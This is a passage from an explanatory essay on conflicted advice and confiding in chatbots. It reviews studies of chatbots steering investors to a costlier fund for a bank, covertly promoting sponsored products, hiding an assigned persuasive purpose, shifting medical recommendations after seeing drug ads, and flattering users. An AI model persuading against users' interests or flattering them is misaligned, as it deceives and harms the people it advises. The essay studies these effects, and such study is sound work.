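| Client's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest led them to raise their suggestions by $4.00. Clients discounted the advice more, ending up $6.02 below it instead of $3.35, but this extra $2.67 was too little to offset the increase. Cain and colleagues think advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected, and partly because they felt less guilty once the client had been warned.

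Coin jars were an imperfect test because people tend to undervalue them, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth than honest advice. A client who discounted the inflated advice could end up further from the jar's true value. The fall in clients' earnings was also just short of statistical significance.

A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided the problem by using the sale prices of four houses, which averaged about $190,000. Each client kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Honest advisers suggested about $204,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. This time clients discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, and discounting tended to improve their estimates. But disclosure affected advisers' and clients' earnings much as it had in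 the jar experiment.

This is partly because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore showed 112 students figures that were 50% too high or too low, then asked them to estimate the true values, such as the population of the United States. The students' estimates shifted towards these figures just as much when the researchers warned them that the figures came from someone trying to make them guess too high or too low.

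Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure clients to follow the advice. In experiments published in 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict, yet were more likely to comply. Refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt, or denied the adviser a payment that both knew about. The pressure eased when people could decide in private or when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure. Chatbot users should feel less of this pressure because they have nobody to offend, so disclosure could in principle protect them better than it protects a broker's clients.

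Laboratory results on disclosure conflict. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

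### A choice between two funds

Greubel and colleagues tested human and AI advisers on the same conflicted task. Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to put into a fund every time. The investor then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index but charged different fees:

- Fund A took 2 units from each payment, and 9% of the final value.
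- Fund B took 6 units from each payment, and 3% of the final value.

Suppose an investor pays in 45 units each time. Fund A deducts 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value at withdrawal, so each payment returns 39.13 units before any market gains or losses. Fund B deducts 6 units and 3%, so each payment returns 37.83. The market multiplies both figures by the same amount, so A returns more than B whether shares rise or fall. For someone who pays in 100 units, A returns 89.18 and B returns 91.18, so B always returns more. The two funds return the same amount when each payment is about 66.7 units.

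Some investors chose a fund alone, and others first exchanged messages with an adviser. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser either the better or the worse fund to promote. The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, received no tips on how to persuade. One version appeared as a neutral AI adviser and another as an adviser provided by the investor's bank. Another participant played the bank and earned a £2.50 bonus if the investor chose the promoted fund. Human advisers could earn the same bonus.

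| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% | – |
| Ordinary people | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| People who reported working as financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |

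Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points or cut it by 29.3, depending on which fund it promoted. The bank's version had about the same influence, although its users knew that the bank might gain from their choice. The published standard errors suggest that this knowledge reduced the 53-point difference between promoting one fund and the other by about seven points at most.

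However, investors learned only that their choice would affect someone's bonus, not which fund would trigger it or how large it was. Clients in the coin-jar experiment knew that the advice was probably too high and could guess lower, whereas the investors could respond sensibly only by checking the fees, which more than a third got wrong on their own.

Financial literacy gave limited protection. Investors who paid in at least 67 units were more financially literate on average, and 87.7% of them chose correctly without advice. When either chatbot promoted the worse fund, fewer than half did. Some of them may have chosen correctly without advice by picking the fund with the lower percentage fee, Fund B, which was the better fund for everyone in this group. If they could not defend this rule of thumb, a chatbot could talk them out of it.

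The stakes were also tiny, since with the index's average growth, choosing the worse fund would cost an investor at most about nine pence. Some investors may have followed the adviser because checking wasn't worth the effort, and people choosing a real pension might be harder to sway. But investors faced the same fees whichever adviser they had, so low stakes alone do not explain why chatbots had more influence than people.

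### Whether people forgive the interest more readily in a machine

A study needs four groups to separate the effect of an adviser's interest from the effect of the adviser being human or AI: human and AI advisers, each with and without disclosure of the interest. Greubel and colleagues had only three, because everyone with a human adviser knew about the bonus.

The missing group, human advisers whose bonus was secret, would have helped decide between the continuity and deference views. If those advisers had also moved choices by about 31 points, disclosure would have failed equally with both kinds of adviser, as the continuity view predicts. If they had moved choices by 50 points, disclosure would have made people discount human advice heavily and machine advice hardly at all, which would be strong evidence for the deference view.

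The AI's larger influence may simply reflect better arguments. An LLM rated the transcripts for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 9, with the adviser's identity hidden, and AI advice averaged 6.22 while human advice averaged 4.73. When the researchers adjusted for these scores, the AI's lead fell from 12.2 points to 2.2, but it was about 6 points when they also adjusted for differences in language. The same model had given the advice, so its ratings may have been biased towards its own style, but a model from another company produced similar results. The professionals' advice had an effect closer to the AI's, although only 200 investors received it.

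Disclosing a conflict of interest therefore does little to protect people from either human or AI advisers. An AI with the same conflict of interest may still do more harm, because it influences people more than most human advisers can.

### Sponsored products

Telling people exactly which products a shop is being paid to promote may not help much either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans to choose an e-book from a large catalogue. They chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored" and varied how the shop promoted them. Afterwards, participants tried to identify the promoted books, and those who had noticed no bias scored zero.

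| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot urged people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot urged people to choose them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promoted them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

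The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which could have been due to chance. Labels may have failed because a label on a sponsored book does not alert readers to how the chatbot describes the other books. The chatbots praised sponsored books, but participants were most likely to choose one when the chatbot had added caveats to the others or described them flatly.

The experiment included no human bookseller, so it can't show that people would have resisted one better. It also doesn't show that participants chose badly. The sponsored books were selected at random, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, about 5% of the persuasive-chatbot users changed their minds and took the money, compared with about 1% of people who had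 used the search engine.

A blunter disclosure has worked better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among participants who saw no disclosure and by 13.1 among those who saw a label identifying it as AI. Almost everyone already knew it was an AI, so the label added little information. The chatbot moved opinions by only 6.3 points among participants who read its instructions, which included the position it would defend and an order to hide its purpose.

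People can therefore discount a machine's advice when they learn that someone has set it up to persuade them. The result concerns politics, though, and the disclosure combined several facts, so much of the effect may have come from learning that the machine had been told to hide its purpose. Few companies would admit to giving such an order, so the disclosure was close to the unrealistically clear kind that Cain and Banker describe.

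### Advertising in chatbots

ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that it reaches 89 countries. An LLM works out what the user wants over several turns of conversation, and advertisers compete for the space in an auction (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*).

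OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it labels them and keeps them visually separate. If it keeps this promise, the advertisements are less like the sponsored books that a chatbot argued for than like those it only listed first, which people chose little more often than chance. But NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users cannot check the promise.

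Keeping advertisements away from the model itself also matters. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study that gave 12 models 33 medical cases, with or without a labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. In four cases, models went from never choosing it to always choosing it. Most of the switches were between reasonable treatments, so a doctor reading the answer would have had no reason to be suspicious. In a sample of written answers, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement.

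This can happen without the user or the model's maker intending any bias, and there may be no interest that anyone would think to disclose. A patient whose doctor has just seen a drug company's representative is in a similar position, but can at least ask about the visit.

Users can sometimes protect themselves by changing how they ask. *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, by Addison Wu and colleagues, found that many models recommended a costlier sponsored flight when their instructions favoured it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models and found that adding a short request to the user's prompt removed the effect in all of them. The paper makes an exception for harmful sponsored products, where comparing options is not enough.

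A user has to suspect a problem before making such a request. Greubel and colleagues would put the burden on the seller. If two products offer the same benefits and one always pays less, a firm would have to record a reason specific to the client before recommending the worse one. EU law already bars firms from paying staff to recommend an investment when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a comparable rule covers programming an AI to make such recommendations.

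## Is confiding in a machine different from confiding in a person?

People tell a confidant things they hide from others. Suppose a woman tells a close friend that she is thinking of leaving her husband. She trusts the friend to keep the secret, and she will probably also give the friend's advice more weight than a colleague's, because the friend knows the whole story and cares how it ends. Either kind of trust could be misplaced, since the friend might gossip, or might keep the secret but give terrible advice.

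On the continuity view, an attentive chatbot will gain the same kind of influence as an attentive person, unless confiding in it feels like telling no one. It may have felt that way to ELIZA's users.

### How many people confide in chatbots

Estimates of how many people confide in chatbots depend on what the survey counts. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

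A survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet use AI for social or emotional purposes. Of these users, 39% occasionally tell AI things they would not tell other people, and 36% think AI cares about their well-being. Most (59%) would rather talk to friends or family than to AI, and only 11% prefer AI.

People in distress turn to chatbots more often for help with their mental health. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought such help from it, including almost half of those with severe psychological distress.

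Kim Da-un (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people"), reports a survey of 1,110 young South Korean job seekers. Asked whom they turn to first with a worry, more named AI (26%) than family (18%) or a partner (13%), though friends ranked highest (31%). Seventy per cent had confided in AI, and 76% of those said they had acted on its advice.

### Fear of judgement

A 2014 experiment at the University of Southern California tested whether people open up more when they think no human is listening. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues describe it in *It's Only a Computer*. Participants talked to Ellie, an animated on-screen interviewer who asked about their sleep and other symptoms, nodded and expressed sympathy. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that software controlled Ellie. They told the rest that a woman in another room could see and hear them and was operating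 Ellie. Whatever participants were told, software controlled Ellie in some interviews and a person did in others.

Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged than the others, averaging 16.5 compared with 18.6. The paper gives this effect as 0.75 standard deviations, but the effect calculated from its averages and standard errors is about 0.4. These participants also tried less to make a good impression. Whether a person was really operating Ellie made no difference to either measure. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) adds that participants who thought they were alone with a computer showed more intense sadness on video.

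The researchers analysed data from only 154 of the 239 people they recruited, partly because they left out anyone who did not believe what they were told about Ellie. The human listener was a stranger watching through a camera, so people might have been more open with a friend than with either version of Ellie.

When people confide in a machine, the absence of an observer seems to matter more than the machine itself. Gratch and colleagues cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler, who found that people disclose more on computerised questionnaires than by traditional methods, especially about illegal or stigmatised behaviour. People also answer more honestly in face-to-face interviews if they can write their answers down and seal them in an envelope. Since the envelope makes people more open without giving them any advice, openness alone is not evidence that people trust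 a machine's judgement.

But embarrassment does affect which adviser people choose. Vereckey, in *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit-card debt and said whether they would rather explain it to a person or an AI. Most preferred a person when the cause was blameless, such as medical bills, but an AI when the cause was frivolous spending. In another, people described an embarrassing problem of their own. They tried to justify their behaviour 33% of the time to a human adviser and 15% of the time to an AI.

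Participants generally thought the human advisers were more competent, so those who chose AI were giving up some expertise to avoid being judged. This can be sensible. Suppose a human adviser solves 80% of problems after hearing the truth and 30% otherwise, while an AI that hears the truth solves 60%. A client who would be honest with the human only half the time has a 55% chance of success with the human, compared with 60% with the AI. A client who would be honest with either has a better chance with the human.

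Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science students for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* and found a similar split between trust and reliance. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI, but avoided asking them because they feared seeming incompetent or being a nuisance. One said of AI, "I use it way more than I probably should." The students knew that AI made mistakes, but they could use it at 2 a.m. and without being judged.

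Eight students from one subject cannot show how common this is, and the researchers had only the students' own accounts of their habits. But if those accounts are accurate, some people over-rely on AI without overtrusting it. Telling them that AI makes mistakes would change little because they already know, but making it less embarrassing to ask a person might help more.

### Flatterers and friends

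A confidant who never judges people may also never object to what they say. The Greek writer Plutarch discussed this problem around AD 100 in *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*. He thought that self-love makes people their own greatest flatterers, so they welcome anyone who confirms their good opinion of themselves. A skilled flatterer is hard to detect because he imitates a friend's frankness. However, he criticises only trifles and ignores serious faults. Plutarch did not want a friend who merely agreed with him, and he suggested changing your own opinions to see whether your companion changes his to match.

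Plutarch's test is easy to try on a chatbot. A man who has quarrelled with his sister can describe the quarrel from his own side, then start a new conversation and describe it from hers. If the chatbot supports whoever is telling the story, its support is no evidence that he was right.

LLMs tend to take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team complained that AI advice does not include "tough love" by default (Stanford University, 2026).

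An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment on the effects of this flattery. 800 people each discussed a real past conflict with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers made the AI sycophantic for some participants and not for others. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more, thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again.

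One possible reason is that the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A good friend might ask how the sister saw the quarrel. A listener can make the user more certain of being right without saying anything false, by discussing only the user's feelings.

The experiment provides good evidence that flattery from an AI affects people's judgement, at least briefly. It provides less evidence of dependence, because the researchers asked people whether they would return but did not observe whether they came to need the AI. Participants talked only to AIs, so a flattering friend might have had an equal or larger effect.

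Critics have questioned the finding that LLMs flatter more than people do. The human answers came from professional columnists and popular replies on Reddit, a discussion website where people often argue with strangers. In one test, the researchers chose 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate of excusing the author was zero. LLMs said the author was not at fault in 51% of cases. This shows that LLMs often excuse people whom a crowd of strangers would blame, but close friends might excuse them too.

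Reddit may also be a poor guide to how kind human advice can be. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked LLMs' advice on well-being above popular Reddit replies for both warmth and effectiveness. A fair test of flattery would have people and LLMs advise the same kind of person in the same kind of conversation.

### Trusted advice that changed nothing

Maier, Cheung and colleagues ran such a test, with 572 people in the final sample. Decision-makers entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was ChatGPT or a person.

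| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the adviser affirmed the person's actions | 87% | 47% | – |
| Conversations in which the adviser openly challenged them | 0% | 3% | – |
| Average length of the adviser's messages in total | 525 words | 65 words | – |
| Average donation suggested, if the adviser named an amount | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Average donation chosen | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

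People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. Yet the differences in donations could easily have been due to chance. About a third of the people with a human adviser doubted that the adviser was human, but excluding them did not change the results for trust or donations.

This null result shows that a large gap in trust ratings doesn't always lead to a large gap in behaviour. It doesn't show that people ignored the AI, because advice changes what people do only if it differs from what they would have done anyway, and the AI mostly went along with them. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested amounts close to those that human advisers suggested, apparently because it adapted to the people it was advising.

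The result also does not show that flattery is harmless. Flattery does harm when someone else would have objected, and the human advisers almost never did. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with one that disagreed with people, which may be why they found an effect on judgements.

The estimates were also imprecise, and were compatible with AI advice lowering the average donation by about £10, compared with no advice, or raising it by about £1. The conversations lasted four or five minutes on average, and nobody had to reveal a secret in them. The experiment compared advisers, so it is only indirect evidence about confidants.

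### Whether intimacy adds weight to a chatbot's advice

People seem to act on AI advice about their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies with it. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the AI's advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had.

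These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. Even in the control group, 59.5% said they had followed its advice, so the personal conversations added only about 16 percentage points. Some people may have claimed to follow advice because they thought the researchers expected it, and others may have been told to do what they already intended. The study had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people would have followed a friend's advice less.

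The study comes close to testing the effect of intimacy in one part, where the researchers gave the AI personal information about half of the people who discussed a personal matter, such as their answers to questions about the problem. In that half, 77.7% later said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. Knowing more about someone therefore seems to give a chatbot slightly more influence, though this may be because the advice suited them better, which would be a good reason to follow it. To isolate the effect of confiding, researchers would have to give identical advice to people who had and had not told the adviser a secret, and do this with both human and AI advisers.

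The personal conversations brought no lasting benefit over talking about hobbies. People felt slightly worse immediately after discussing a problem than after discussing a hobby, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. More contact does not seem to change this. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), some people talked for a month to an AI that tried to build a relationship with them. They felt better at first, but the effect faded, and their emotional and social health did not measurably improve.

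People still consider the advice itself. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

People seem to give a partner's advice more weight because of affection, and a human name may give an AI some of the same advantage. In the research on romantic partners that Dolan describes, people imagined inheriting $10,000, chose an investment fund and then received a recommendation to switch. They were as willing to follow advice from an AI called "Alex" as advice from their partner.

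An imaginary conversation about funds probably captures very little of a real relationship, so this result doesn't show that people felt "Alex" cared about them as their partner did. The experiment had 298 people in three groups, so it could also have missed a moderate difference between "Alex" and the partner. In another version of the experiment, people were just as willing to follow a partner who had used AI, so a machine's advice may gain influence when a loved one passes it on.

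People do not always choose the adviser that agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas and three AI advisers:

- One recommended the choice that fitted the person's values, for reasons that also fitted them.
- One recommended that choice for reasons that did not fit the person's values.
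- One reasoned from the person's values but recommended the opposite choice.

If someone cares most about family and has to decide whether to accept a promotion, the last adviser might say that the extra money would help the family. People chose this kind of adviser 40% of the time, about eight to ten percentage points more often than either of the others. They may have wanted a new perspective from someone who seemed to understand what mattered to them.

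This appears to contradict Cheng's finding that people prefer flattery, but the dilemmas in Park's study were not the participants' own. People welcome a challenge more easily when it concerns a stranger's promotion than when it concerns their own quarrel. The researchers also used a questionnaire to infer which choice each person would favour, and may sometimes have guessed wrong. People became more cautious when they imagined giving the AI more power. They refused all three advisers 12% of the time when they would only consult one, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf.

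### What limits a human confidant

Human confidants get tired of listening. A friend who has heard the same complaint about a boss every week for three months may say it is time to look for another job. This can be unpleasant to hear, but it shows the person that talking has stopped helping. Friends also have troubles of their own, and listening to them can put one's own in proportion. A chatbot will discuss the boss at any hour, as often as the user wants, without losing patience.

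A friend may know the user's boss, or have seen how the user behaved in their last job, and so be able to question the user's account. A chatbot usually has only that account. Because the friendship continues, the friend will see how the advice turns out and may have to answer for it. This gives friends a reason to be careful, although it can make them too polite to object.

The law protects some confidences between people. In the United States, courts generally cannot force lawyers to reveal what clients told them in confidence to get legal advice. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court recognised a similar privilege in federal courts for conversations with licensed psychotherapists. These privileges have exceptions, and they do not cover conversations with friends. They also do not normally cover what someone tells a chatbot, even if they would tell a therapist the same thing.

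Confiding in a chatbot creates a transcript, whereas a friend might be made to testify but would probably have forgotten the exact words. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case that had nothing to do with most of the users. The order applied to new conversations until that September.

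People who confide in a chatbot because nobody is listening may therefore be wrong about who could read their words later. Ellie's interviews show how easily this can happen. Some participants who believed they were alone with a computer were really talking to a person, and they were no more guarded than the rest. Still, The Next Web (2026) reports that 71% of Americans in a Pew survey expected AI to make personal data less secure. According to So, AI advisers lose their appeal if clients fear that a human will see what they disclosed. An honest company could then have to choose between telling users about its records and keeping users comfortable enough to talk.

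### People with no one else to tell

People without a close friend or an affordable therapist may have nobody but a chatbot to confide in. In Elon University's survey, 38% of those who used AI for social or emotional purposes said they sometimes chatted with it just to feel less alone. Someone too ashamed to tell another person about their debts may at least learn from a chatbot what help exists.

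The experiments on well-being are weak evidence about these people. Luettgau and colleagues recruited from the general population and compared two kinds of conversation with an AI. A lonely person might benefit from both and still appear in the results to have gained nothing from personal advice. A better test would offer a chatbot to a random half of a group of isolated people and follow everyone for several months, recording how they felt and how often they saw other people.

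*Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help. These figures reflect opinion, and most respondents have probably never used a chatbot in this way. The American Psychological Association says AI tools could help meet the demand for mental health care but work best alongside a licensed professional.

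Chatbots could also help people reach a human adviser. Ellie's designers wanted to screen patients who were reluctant to seek care, so that doctors would have more honest answers. Pal and colleagues suggest that an AI could turn a student's private question into a post for a class forum or a question for a teaching assistant. The student could work out the embarrassing part in private and still get an answer from someone who knows the subject.
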